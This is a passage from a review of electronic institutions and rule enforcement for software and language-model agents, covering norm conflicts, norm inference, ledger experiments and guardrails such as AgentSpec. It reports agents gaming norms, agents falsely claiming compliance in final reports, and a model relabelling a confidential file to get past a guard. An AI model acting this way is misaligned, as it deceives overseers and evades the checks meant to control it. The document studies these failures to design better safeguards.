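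A third method, borrowed from argumentation theory, treats each norm as an argument that attacks the norms it conflicts with. It looks for the largest set of norms that do not attack each other and that together attack every outside norm that attacks one of them. If all attacks are mutual, the second condition adds nothing, because any norm in the set that is attacked also attacks its attacker. The method gives a different result only if preferences, which it does not supply, make some attacks one-way, so that a strong norm attacks a weak one but not the reverse.

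Some designs leave the choice to the agent. In one, the agent adds the value of obeying the first norm to the value of breaking the second, including any rewards and punishments, and compares the total with that of doing the reverse. Agents need some such method, but if an institution relies on it, a self-interested agent will probably break the norm with the lighter penalty, which may be the more important one.

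An institution could also rewrite its rules. In Tingting Li's work, agents belong to two institutions specified in InstAL. When the institutions conflict, a learning program searches for the smallest change to the lower-ranking one that would make it consistent with the other. This prevents the same conflict from arising again, whereas curtailing a norm at run time leaves the rules that caused the conflict in place.

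All these methods can apply an order of priority, but somebody has to choose that order. Santos and colleagues found that work on norm conflicts had paid little attention to ethics, which they considered a serious gap for technologies such as driverless cars.

### Conflicts that a comparison of names misses

The three-part test finds conflicts between norms about the same action. It would miss a conflict between a duty to pay a fee and a ban on claiming expenses, because "pay" and "claim" are different words. The research project has this problem if it chooses the commercial analysis service, because the service charges a fee and the contract allows claims only for staff and travel.

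Kollingbaum and colleagues handle such indirect conflicts by letting the designer state how actions are related. If the designer states that paying for something leads to claiming it, the software turns the duty to pay the fee into a duty to claim it, which the ordinary test can compare with the ban. The software can also follow a chain of these statements from one agent's duties to another's. For example, a duty to report an experiment leads to a duty to carry it out, and then to a duty to send the data to a subcontractor, who must analyse it. The subcontractor may be subject to a ban that nobody else on the project knows about.

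Whether two norms conflict can also depend on relationships between people and organisations. Santos and colleagues describe a program, the Conflict Checker, that takes these into account. In their example, a university's permission to issue a call for papers passes to one of its institutes, then to the institute's professors, including one called John. The program can then compare the permission with any norm that names John. It also recognises actions that an agent cannot perform at the same time, so it can find a conflict between two obligations even when neither involves a ban.

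The companion paper's method transfers any norm about an action with several parts to each of those parts. This works for obligations, since an agent that must deliver goods must also load them and drive them to the customer. But it fails for prohibitions, because a ban on delivering goods does not forbid loading a lorry. The agent can obey the ban by not driving the goods to the customer. A system that follows the printed definition would wrongly report a conflict between this ban and a duty to load the lorry for another purpose.

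Santos and colleagues found that every method they reviewed for detecting indirect conflicts can use only the relationships that a designer has stated. If the designer has not stated that paying leads to claiming, the software will not find the conflict over the fee.

The survey's other main finding is that all the methods for detecting conflicts between norms compare them two at a time. Suppose a buyer has 100 euros and owes three sellers 40 euros each by noon. Any two of the debts come to 80 euros, so comparing them in pairs reveals no conflict, but all three come to 120 euros, more than the buyer has. To find this conflict, the software would have to add up all three debts and compare the total with the buyer's balance.

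## How are abstract and unwritten rules handled?

Many rules don't reach software in a form it can use. A law may rely on a word, such as "discriminate", that matches no action in the system. A specification may not cover the case at hand. Participants may also follow an unwritten convention. These gaps have different causes, and closing one does little to close the others.

### A ban on discrimination, but no action called "discriminate"

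An organ-transplant regulation forbids discrimination between potential recipients on grounds such as age, race or religion. Vázquez-Salceda (2005), in *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, writes the ban on age discrimination as *F(discriminate(x, y, age))*, where *F* stands for "forbidden". Software cannot enforce this formula because the allocation procedure has no "discriminate" action, only actions such as checking an organ and assigning it to a patient.

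Lawmakers choose abstract terms deliberately. In *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, Grossi and Dignum explain that a norm without concrete details can regulate many situations over time without amendment. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues (2007) make the same point in *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior*. A ban on certain database queries would be easier to check than an abstract norm, but somebody would have to rewrite it whenever the database changed.

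Besides norms with vague words, Vázquez-Salceda lists as abstract those that leave out when something must happen or who must do it, and those about things the organisation cannot control or verify.

His remedy is to define the abstract terms through layers of constitutive rules. A donor counts as consenting, for example, if the donor signs a contract, carries a will or tells the family. The duty to distribute organs appropriately passes through three layers:

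1. *Abstract.* The national transplant organisation must ensure that the distribution of organs is appropriate.
2. *Concrete.* Before assigning an organ, it must ensure the organ's quality and its compatibility with the recipient.
3. *Procedure.* The software runs both checks and then assigns the organ.

A version for AMELI represents the quality check as a message. An agent that has said "assign" in a certain scene is obliged to say "quality ensured" in that scene.

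Each layer can lose part of the original rule. An allocation that favours younger patients can pass both checks and so count as "appropriate" even if it is discriminatory. The AMELI version, read literally, also gets the order wrong, because the obligation arises only after the assignment, when the check should already have happened. It also requires only a message, so a hospital that says "quality ensured" without examining the organ has complied.

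A designer can correct the order and demand a laboratory result with the message, but the definitions are harder to repair. If discrimination were defined to include using a patient's age to rank recipients, the ban would allow a program to use retirement status instead and forbid it from reserving a small organ for a child. Adding exceptions helps, but in 2005 Vázquez-Salceda saw no efficient software for reasoning with rules that later rules can override. The alternative was to work out the exceptions by hand and repeat the translation after each change in the law, which is practical only if the law seldom changes.

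### The patient who could not consent

More recent work gives designers better tools for this translation. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users turn broad principles into rules that software can check. For each principle, the process identifies a stand-in that the agent can detect. In the paper's example, a robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, and the stand-in for respecting the person's autonomy is whether the person assents to a call for help.

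The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids the call during that time if the person does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call when the person may need it most. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must now be able to check whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether there is an answer.

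A program called LEGOS can find this mistake automatically. It searches for a sequence of events that obeys all the rules and in which the robot calls for help for an unresponsive person, and here it finds none. Designers must first state that the robot must be able to make such a call, so LEGOS would miss the mistake if nobody had thought of unconscious patients.

A correction to a rule can also be lost when the rule is implemented in software. Calinescu and colleagues write that the filter applying the revised rule at run time prevents the call unless the person assents. A programmer who followed that description would reintroduce the original mistake.

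Agents can also exploit exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent trained by rewards learns to game its norms, for example by bringing about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. If the robot were rewarded for finishing the cooking, it might learn to ask about the call in a way that invites a refusal.

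The revised rule also shortens the ban on calling from four minutes to one, so that it cannot block a call about a fire. The rule does not cover what the robot may do in the second minute if a conscious person still refuses help, so that depends on the system's default.

### What happens to acts that nobody listed?

AMELI's protocols allow only the messages that the designer has listed, while a system built on prohibitions allows anything the designer has not forbidden. Calinescu and colleagues name two resulting errors: a set of rules is over-restrictive if it rules out desirable behaviour, and insufficient if it fails to prevent undesirable behaviour.

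| An act the designer did not foresee | Refuse unless listed | Allow unless forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Useful or harmless | Refused: the rules are over-restrictive | Goes through |
| Harmful | Refused | Goes through: the rules are insufficient |

Suppose a buyer at the fish auction opens a box labelled as prawns and finds squid. If the protocol has no message for returning a box, the software blocks the return, even though the seller would have accepted it. If the software instead blocks only the actions on a list of prohibitions, the return goes through, but so does one buyer's offer to pay another to stop bidding if the designer forgot to forbid it.

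Wrongly refusing an act is easier to discover than wrongly allowing one. A wrongly refused buyer receives a failure message and can complain, so the designer soon learns of the gap, whereas a harmful act that the software allows looks like ordinary business, and the people it hurts may never find out. This favours refusal where a mistake would be serious and the activity involves few kinds of action, as in an auction. In more varied work, constant refusals may drive people to deal elsewhere.

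Refusing unlisted acts is not always safe. If nobody listed "call for help" among the robot's permitted acts, the robot will leave a fallen patient on the floor. Neither permitting nor refusing unlisted acts by default can supply a duty that the designer left out. A protocol that refuses unlisted message types may still let through harmful content in the listed ones.

Lawyers and economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give to AI systems with contracts that cannot cover every case. The parties to a contract may fail to imagine a situation, may find it too expensive to describe, or may know that no court could verify it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a third party fill it once more is known. A promise to deliver 100 pounds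 of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably do not mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not depend on vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it. Courts, employers and ordinary manners add implied terms to the worker's contract, and the worker can predict most of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar support from outside their specifications. They do not think designers can solve the problem by building in one community's values, because the right answer varies. For example, the boxes might contain urgent medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

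In the economics of contracts, somebody must have the authority to decide questions that a contract does not settle. An institution that refuses unlisted acts by default keeps that authority, while one that permits them gives it to the agent. A third option is to suspend the act and refer it to a person or an arbitrator. This suits the squid better than a bid, because the other buyers cannot wait for a ruling mid-round.

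Adding more checkable rules can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about work that is only partly measurable. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, if an institution rewards agents for sending the "quality ensured" message, they may send it more often while taking less care over the organs.

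### Working out a rule from rebukes

When nobody has written a rule down, a newcomer can still try to infer it from what others do. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues developed a method that relies on visible sanctions, such as a rebuke. Suppose an auction has an unwritten rule that buyers tip the porter. A new agent could discover it as follows:

1. It records what each buyer does, for example bid, pay, collect the box and leave.
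2. It separates the sequences that ended in a rebuke from those that did not.
3. It looks for actions that the rebuked buyers have in common. They all paid and left, but so did everyone else, so these actions alone do not explain the rebukes.
4. It searches the other sequences for the same actions with something added. Buyers who paid, tipped the porter and left received no rebuke, so tipping becomes a candidate for an obligation.
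5. It asks another agent whether the candidate really is a rule.

An unwritten prohibition is easier to find than an unwritten duty because the forbidden act appears in the records before the rebuke. When someone neglects a duty, the required act is missing from the records, so the agent has to compare offenders with those who complied. The last step, asking another agent, is useful because several candidate rules may fit the records equally well, although in an open system the agent who answers may lie.

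Learning norms from sanctions requires violations, so it reveals little in a society where almost everyone complies. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes an approach by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi that does not require the observer to see sanctions. The observer works out what goal each agent is pursuing and which plans would achieve it. If agents consistently avoid a convenient route, there may be a rule against using it. However, a few violations can mislead the basic version.

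In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) combine both kinds of evidence. For each possible norm, their program compares how probable the observed behaviour would be if the norm existed with how probable it would be if there were no norm. It uses the ratio of the two probabilities to decide how far to raise or lower the odds that the norm exists.

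Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all robots would use a certain corridor if no rule forbade it. If a rule does forbid it, 10% use the corridor anyway, and half of those receive a rebuke. Robots also receive rebukes for unrelated reasons after 1% of journeys.

| Observation | Probability if there is a ban | Probability if there is none | Effect on the odds of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
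| The robot avoids the corridor | About 90% | About 50% | Multiplied by 1.8 |
| It uses the corridor and receives a rebuke | About 5% | 0.5% | Multiplied by about 10 |
| It uses the corridor and nobody objects | About 5% | 49.5% | Divided by about 10 |

Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a ban on using the corridor. If ten robots avoid it and one is rebuked for using it, the odds become about 3.6 to 1 in favour of a ban. One rebuke shifts the odds about as much as four robots avoiding the corridor.

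Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents moving through a network with almost 2,000 possible norms. The observer adopted the ten most likely. Its best F1 score was 0.95, where 1 means finding every real norm and no false ones. When violations were rare, the observer complied with the norms at least 70% of the time if many were in force, and up to 99% of the time if few were. It did considerably better when it could see sanctions.

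The observer's task was made easier because it knew which plans were available to the others. It could also find only rules of a few simple forms, such as "never enter this place" or "after this place, go to that one". *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses richer forms. A prohibition there can depend on circumstances, such as a ban on entering a place that has apples and lies in foreign territory, and an obligation can have a trigger and a time limit. An observer still cannot learn a rule that its language cannot express.

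Inference also reveals only the rules that participants enforce, and the institution may need to stop some of them. If regular buyers rebuke anyone who outbids them, a newcomer will learn not to outbid them as readily as it learns a harmless rule such as tipping the porter. An operator who infers such a rule from the logs still has to decide whether to adopt or forbid it.

### Conventions that language models form among themselves

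Conventions can also arise in a population of agents that had none. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population had 24 agents running on the same language model. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. An agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

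With all four models, every agent eventually used the same letter. This happened by round 15 for three of the models and later for Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents with 26 letters to choose from.

Some letters won more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. With only Q and M available, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 56.3% in their third. The increase came from how they reacted to mismatches, which testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

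The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The lowest figure came from a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one committed agent was enough. The highest came from Llama 2 and was a majority of the population. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

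Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known coordination game and reproduced the outcome from their training data. They also considered it trivial that an agent repeats a letter that has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) answered that different pairs first agree on different letters, so the population would never converge if every agent stuck to its first success. When the researchers asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the answer was always one opponent. The researchers also argued that a model following a memorised script would not adopt the choice of a committed minority.

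The reply deals well with the claim that the outcome was scripted, but the agreement itself needs little explanation. In the detailed results, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Almost any program that behaved this way would converge, and would also yield to opponents that never change. The group's bias and the very different thresholds are more surprising. All these findings come from older models, arbitrary letters and populations in which every agent runs on the same model, so the percentages are a poor guide to a mixed market.

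In an early report from a less controlled setting, Yee and Sharma found norms forming on Moltbook, a social network for software agents with more than 770,000 registered members, about 12% of them active (cited in Ruan 2026, *Governance by Design*).

Conventions like the one in the experiment are difficult for an electronic institution to handle because every letter was a valid move. If a protocol offers several ways to open a negotiation and the traders settle on one, a newcomer that picks another may find no partners, even though it has broken no rule. A committed group can later change the convention using only valid messages, which a governor has no reason to block. The designer can prevent this by writing one opening into the protocol, but then the traders can't change it if they want to.

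### Can a language model interpret the rules?

A language model can apply a word such as "discriminate" to a case without a chain of definitions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses one in this way. When one agent reports another, the model receives the norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report. It returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 0 for no violation, with a short explanation. Its instructions tell it to ignore unstated norms, so it is meant to interpret the written rules but not to enforce conventions of its own. A dishonest reporter could still try to sway the verdict through the stated reason.

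A model can interpret only the rules it has. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight leading models in workflows where each agent had its own department's policies but not those of the others. The models broke policies in 14% to 98% of cases, mostly when data crossed from one department to another. Another kind of violation was combining harmless data to infer something sensitive, which every model except Opus did in 60% to 85% of cases. The policies were written down, but they were effectively unwritten for the agents that needed them and did not have them. A check at the point where data leaves a department could close this gap if it had that department's policy, whereas better interpretation by the agents would not have.

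Models are also unreliable judges of their own conduct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule in realistic work tasks. The totals for five models, all from the group with the most violations, are:

| What the final report did | Reports (out of 99) |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed compliance | 44 |
| Described the act without calling it a violation | 35 |
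| Disclosed the violation but justified it | 12 |
| Disclosed the violation | 6 |
| Left it out | 2 |

Models with fewer violations usually disclosed them, and two, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never falsely claimed compliance in their 15 runs combined. The 35 reports in the second row state the brute fact but don't classify it, so a separate judge could classify it from the reports. For the 44 false claims, the judge would need an independent log.

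Social norms pose a further problem because the right answer depends on where the user lives. *Cultural Compass* (2026) presents an automated way to detect violations of these norms in models' replies, using a published collection of norms from different countries. It compared Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o country by country for less than $500. Each model replied only once to each prompt, and replies vary randomly, so a small difference between countries may be due to chance.

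These studies measure how often models break norms or admit to it, not how accurately they judge other agents. Even a good accuracy score can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time about both guilty and innocent acts, and 100 of 10,000 acts are violations. It catches 95 violations but also flags 495 innocent acts, so if an institution fined agents automatically on these verdicts, about five fines in six would be wrong.

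Fixed rules have errors too, but people can find them in advance. Bădică and colleagues contrast language models with older systems built on explicit rules. Developers can trace each step of a rule-based system, and it gives the same answer every time, but it fails when a question falls outside its rules. A language model will still answer such a question, and a wrong answer may look plausible. A designer has to add a new rule to an explicit system only once, but must include it in every prompt to a language model or put the model through costly retraining.

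The loss of predictability matters most before an agent acts. A buyer can query AMELI's governor about its obligations and rely on the answer. If a model decided afresh whether each bid was "fair", neither the buyer nor an auditor could predict the result, and two identical bids might be judged differently. Using a model in this way offers little benefit for rules about bids, payments and deadlines. But a fixed check for "proper feedback" or "discrimination" may be so far from the real rule that its predictability is worth much less.

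A model's judgement is easier to accept when people can review it before it has any irreversible effect. At the design stage, a model can propose definitions and unusual cases, such as the unconscious patient, for people to test before the software applies the definitions as fixed rules. While the institution is running, a model can judge whether an act falls under an abstract term. Uncertain cases would go to a person, and the accused would have a right of appeal. The institution can log each ruling with its reasons. When the same question keeps coming up and reviewers agree on the answer, the designer can make that answer a constitutive rule, which later agents can look up before they act.

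## Do an institution's guarantees survive a change of agents?

Designers of electronic institutions have long claimed that the rules hold no matter which agents take part. Esteva and colleagues called AMELI "architecturally neutral" because it accepts agents of any design, written in any language. They also required that no participant be able to jeopardise the institution's operation. d'Inverno and colleagues add that an agent's act keeps its consequences even if the agent forgets the act. If Ana's software agent wins a box of prawns, then crashes and restarts with no memory of the sale, the debt remains.

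The argument for this claim comes from the design, in which a scene manager's checks do not depend on the sender's beliefs or goals, so two agents that send the same message at the same point get the same answer. But software can have bugs, and an agent may be able to alter the record that the software consults. The AMELI paper's only demonstration is the double auction in which BIGWire's demand failed. Arcos and colleagues describe SIMDEI, a tool that runs an institution with different populations of agents before it opens, but they present it mainly as a way to check whether a market behaves as its designer intended.

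When Marsden and colleagues searched the literature in 2026, they found that researchers had asserted from the architecture that an institution's guarantees do not depend on its agents, and had sometimes verified this formally. They found no study that had measured it by damaging and replacing the agents in a lasting simulated world. The nearest precedent they found was a 1993 economics experiment in which Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that bid at random, and the market remained almost as efficient. In GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a common resource, outcomes collapsed with weaker models. Marsden and colleagues point out that GovSim's software does not enforce the outcomes it measures, so the collapse did not break a guarantee.

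### A mining settlement with replaceable minds

Marsden and colleagues ran their experiment in Copperhollow, the simulated settlement whose ledger accepts or refuses every attempted act. Five inhabitants have standing duties, such as drawing water, mining ore and hauling it. Normally each inhabitant is a deterministic program with its own store of beliefs. The researchers fixed five properties in advance:

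1. There is a single accepted history, which no agent can split or redefine.
2. The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
3. The institution's record is enough to reconstruct each agent's duties.
4. The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

For each intervention, they wrote down their predictions and scoring rules before building the tools. They then interfered with the agents while keeping the ledger's rules fixed, for a total of 114 runs, including controls.

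In some runs, the researchers removed parts of the agents' software. Removing the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs did the most damage. The average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from about 17 a run to 6. The agents also drew less water, which changed the result of the settlement's public review of its supply. All five properties held, but these runs barely tested the ledger, because no agent attempted an invalid act in any of the 21.

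In other runs, the researchers killed the agents in the middle of a task and started new processes ten simulated minutes later. The institution sent the new processes their duties, and work resumed within another ten minutes. The ledger accepted no work twice.

These restarts were simple in one respect, because the new process replaced the old one. If someone copies an agent that is still running, the institution has to decide who owes what. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares three sets of rules for the same copy. Under the first, an ordinary market for tasks, the copy enters as a new supplier with its own duties and pay. Under the second, the original owner licenses the skill, and a temporary program without an account performs each task and then disappears, so the copy is never a participant. Under the third, the copy is a recognised successor that inherits the original's standing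 commitment but not its money. Whether a copy inherits the original's obligations therefore depends on the institution's rules, and a designer who expects agents to copy themselves has to write those rules.

In 12 runs, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, replaced all five minds. It received information from the institution and kept no memory outside its own process. In quiet conditions, the ledger accepted between 321 and 429 acts a run, compared with 16 to 18 for the original agents. The model claimed 2,581 times that it had completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. When the model's process was killed, its replacement had only the institution's information to work from, and the ledger again accepted no work twice.

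The language model also handled refusals better. When another party had reserved a resource, the original agents tried to use it 42, 41 and 39 times in the three runs, and the ledger refused every attempt. The language model tried once, once and three times. Marsden and colleagues had identified this in advance as the test most likely to count against their own agents, which record refusals but never use them when choosing what to do.

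*Misled agents.* Finally, the researchers told every agent about a batch of ore that had never existed. The agents differed only in how far their settings made them trust the source:

| Treatment of the source | Attempts based on the false claim, in each of three runs | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
| Believed without any check | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Distrusted | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

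In the six runs where agents believed the claim, the ledger refused 5,455 attempts. The researchers traced 5,448 of these step by step to the false testimony. Each run also contained one attempt that the ledger did not accept but that has no recorded refusal, as would happen if it were still pending when the run ended.

The ledger kept the false claim out of the settlement's history but did not correct the agents, which wasted about 900 attempts a run. They avoided this waste only when they distrusted the source.

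### When the institution blames the wrong person

In separate runs, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents fixed and changed how the institution handled evidence. Saboteurs cut a mine's supports at night, and the rock face collapses days later. A tribunal, implemented as a fixed set of software rules, can then identify sabotage, blame an innocent inhabitant or leave the collapse unexplained.

Tool marks are good evidence of sabotage, but the examiners do not look closely at a face they already believe is failing. A face with cut supports soon shows signs of failure, so it can easily pass for an old problem. One rule prevents this by requiring each warning sign to include the reading it replaced. If a face was sound yesterday and is alarming today, the examiners then know to look closely.

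| 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent inhabitant blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The rule turned 40 false accusations into correct verdicts. Results improved in six of the eleven starting conditions and worsened in none. The number of unexplained cases stayed the same, so the tribunal had not become more cautious. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing the improvement, so it confirms a known repair.

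When the researchers made the record of earlier readings unreliable, false accusations rose about tenfold. An operator who watched only the tribunal's output would have missed the fault, because the tribunal reached just as many verdicts as before and a routine check on whether they had sufficient grounds showed an improvement.

The inhabitants' beliefs could also mislead the tribunal. When the tool marks were unreadable, a tribunal that consulted those beliefs blamed an innocent inhabitant in 60 of 102 cases, while one that ignored them left all 102 unexplained. But nobody had seen the saboteurs, so the beliefs contained little except suspicions about poor maintenance. The researchers then gave one inhabitant a truthful first-hand memory of each crime where possible. Even without readable tool marks, the tribunal then named the right saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, and it never named the wrong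 person on a witness's evidence. Ignoring all testimony would therefore be a poor general rule.

None of the five properties rules out a false accusation. An electronic institution with poor rules of evidence could likewise fine an innocent agent while following its rules exactly. Better agents would not fix this. The agents' own software stayed the same throughout these runs.

### Did the properties hold by construction?

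Marsden and colleagues anticipate the objection that a ledger written to refuse invalid acts will unsurprisingly refuse them. They reply that designers also intend databases to keep consistent records, and it is still worth testing whether a database does so under load. By their account, the runs tested the first four properties. The ban on accepting false completions also held, but the runs did not test it because no agent made a false claim.

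This reply is fair, but it limits what the results can show. If a check really takes no input from an agent's beliefs, changing those beliefs cannot change the check's result, and no experiment is needed to show that. The experiment is a useful stress test of whether this particular program works as intended after crashes and thousands of repeated attempts, but it does not establish a general law about institutions.

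Another experiment shows that such a test can fail. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave language models a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. The model could use a specialist inside its own organisation or a more rewarding one outside, but sending the file outside required approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive content. Two of the versions tested had a guard, a piece of ordinary code that checked each action before it took effect:

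- One guard read the file's current permission label. In some scenarios, an ordinary operation such as relabelling the file could change that label. This guard let violations through in 22 of 384 runs.
- The other guard checked the original restriction and any valid approval since. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 of 384 runs and let none through.

DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. So with the first guard, the institution's safety depended on which model took part, even though the guard was outside the model. An institution's guarantee is independent of its agents only if the agents cannot change the facts its checks rely on.

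A detailed written rule also led to no violations in 384 runs, unlike the written prohibition in the Cournot experiment. The four models never attempted a forbidden action under that rule, but a different model might, and a written rule would not block the attempt.

In one run, the DeepSeek model recognised that the policy blocked the outside specialist, relabelled the file and then sent it. Nobody had told it to look for a loophole. The settlement experiment did not test for this behaviour. Its agents were weakened, restarted, replaced or misled, but none had a goal that rewarded getting round the ledger. A capable agent trying 900 different acts would test the rules much more thoroughly than a confused one repeating the same invalid act 900 times.

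The settlement results have other limits. They come from one simulated world and one replacement model, and the tests that changed the agents had three runs per condition. The researchers stopped a pilot with another model because its different speed changed how often the agents interacted with the world. They never changed both the agents and the institution's rules of evidence in the same experiment. They have published checksums and verification records but not the software, so other groups cannot yet repeat the runs.

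### Guardrails on a single agent

Most developers who want to control a language-model agent do not build an institution around it. They add guardrails, which are checks outside the model on what it receives or does. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has three main parts, as in their example of an agent that can make bank transfers:

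- *Trigger.* The agent is about to make a transfer.
- *Condition.* The recipient is not a family member.
- *Response.* Ask the user to approve the transfer.

If the user says no, the transfer does not happen. A rule can also stop the agent, trigger a preset action instead, or prompt the model with the rule it is about to break so that it makes a new plan. AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It can step in before an action, after the agent observes the result, or when the agent marks its task as finished.

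Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. One, a programming agent, received 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online, and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers found that 58 of the others did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs that could leak secrets through side effects such as timing.

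These rules referred each flagged program to a person, so preventing harm depended on that person's judgment. The researchers did the reviewing themselves and let 58 flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. In everyday use, the protection would depend on users who may be in a hurry and know less about code.

In a simulated home, a robot agent without rules completed some hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it completed no hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it or failed to finish its journey.

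These results are strong, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that appear in the tests. The results show that the language can express useful rules, but they give less evidence about dangers nobody foresaw.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some were crude. One banned the robot from pouring any liquid, so it could not water a houseplant, and another made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. The paper gives the share of unsafe robot cases caught as 71% in one place and 96% in another, so the true rate is unclear.

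The checks take almost no time. Reading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds, and testing its conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the programming agent and 1.1 for the robot. Their tasks took 25.4 and 9.8 seconds on average. These figures exclude the time a user takes to approve an action or a model takes to reconsider it, which could easily be longer than the task.

### What governors have that guardrails lack

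Like a governor, AgentSpec checks a proposed action before it takes effect, applies explicit rules that people can read, and works without access to the model's internals. Both also need complete mediation, which means checking every action the rules cover. For example, one suggested check for file deletion looks for a particular command in the agent's code, so a program that deleted the file by other means would pass.

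The main difference is that an AgentSpec condition can refer only to the user's request and to one agent's own actions and observations. If a restaurant's buying agent runs under AgentSpec, its developer can stop it from spending more than 500 euros. But this rule is attached to the restaurant's agent and not to the role of buyer, so the seller cannot assume that other buyers have the same rule, or any rule. Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers address this problem by comparing hashes to confirm that both sides are applying the same law, but the AgentSpec paper describes no equivalent.

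AgentSpec also has no shared institutional facts. The condition about family members sorts recipients into categories, much as a constitutive rule does, but only for one agent. When the agent sends money, AgentSpec can check the transfer but does not make it count as payment for a box of prawns. The seller's software has to determine that separately and may classify the transfer differently.

Duties between agents are missing for the same reason. A developer can imitate a duty with a rule that pays any outstanding bill when the agent finishes its task, which works if the bill appears in the agent's own history. But the seller cannot look up the debt, and if the buyer's developer deletes the rule, nothing in the seller's system changes. In AMELI, the buyer's governor holds the record of the debt, and the buyer's developer cannot edit it.

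One large practical advantage of guardrails is that a developer can install them without anyone else's agreement. They are suited to preventing harms that an agent can cause alone, such as deleting files or pouring water on a laptop. Setting up an institution requires persuading the other parties to join, which is worth the trouble only when they have dealings with one another.

Some harms also come from combinations of acts, as when the two Cournot firms divided the market. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, as Pierucci and colleagues do, that aligning agents one at a time is not enough. They treat shared rules as part of what makes a population a society. Ghoroghi objects that work on making each agent safe cannot settle who is accountable for a harmful outcome that no single agent chose. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* and Ghoroghi's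 paper both propose research and do not test these claims.

Separate guardrails also have no way to break a tie when two buyers say "mine" at once.

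## Have electronic institutions been used outside research?

A few electronic institutions have been used outside research, but little documentation of them exists. The largest documented case is a hotel management system in Latin America, followed by a pilot with two Catalan fish auctions. The best-known water market built as an electronic institution was a simulator.

### Checking in at a hotel

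Grupo TCA, a software company in Monterrey, Mexico, sells hotels systems for reservations, reception, housekeeping and accounts. Robles, Noriega and colleagues (2006) report in *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* that an agent-based version was operating in 10 hotels with 2,040 rooms in total.

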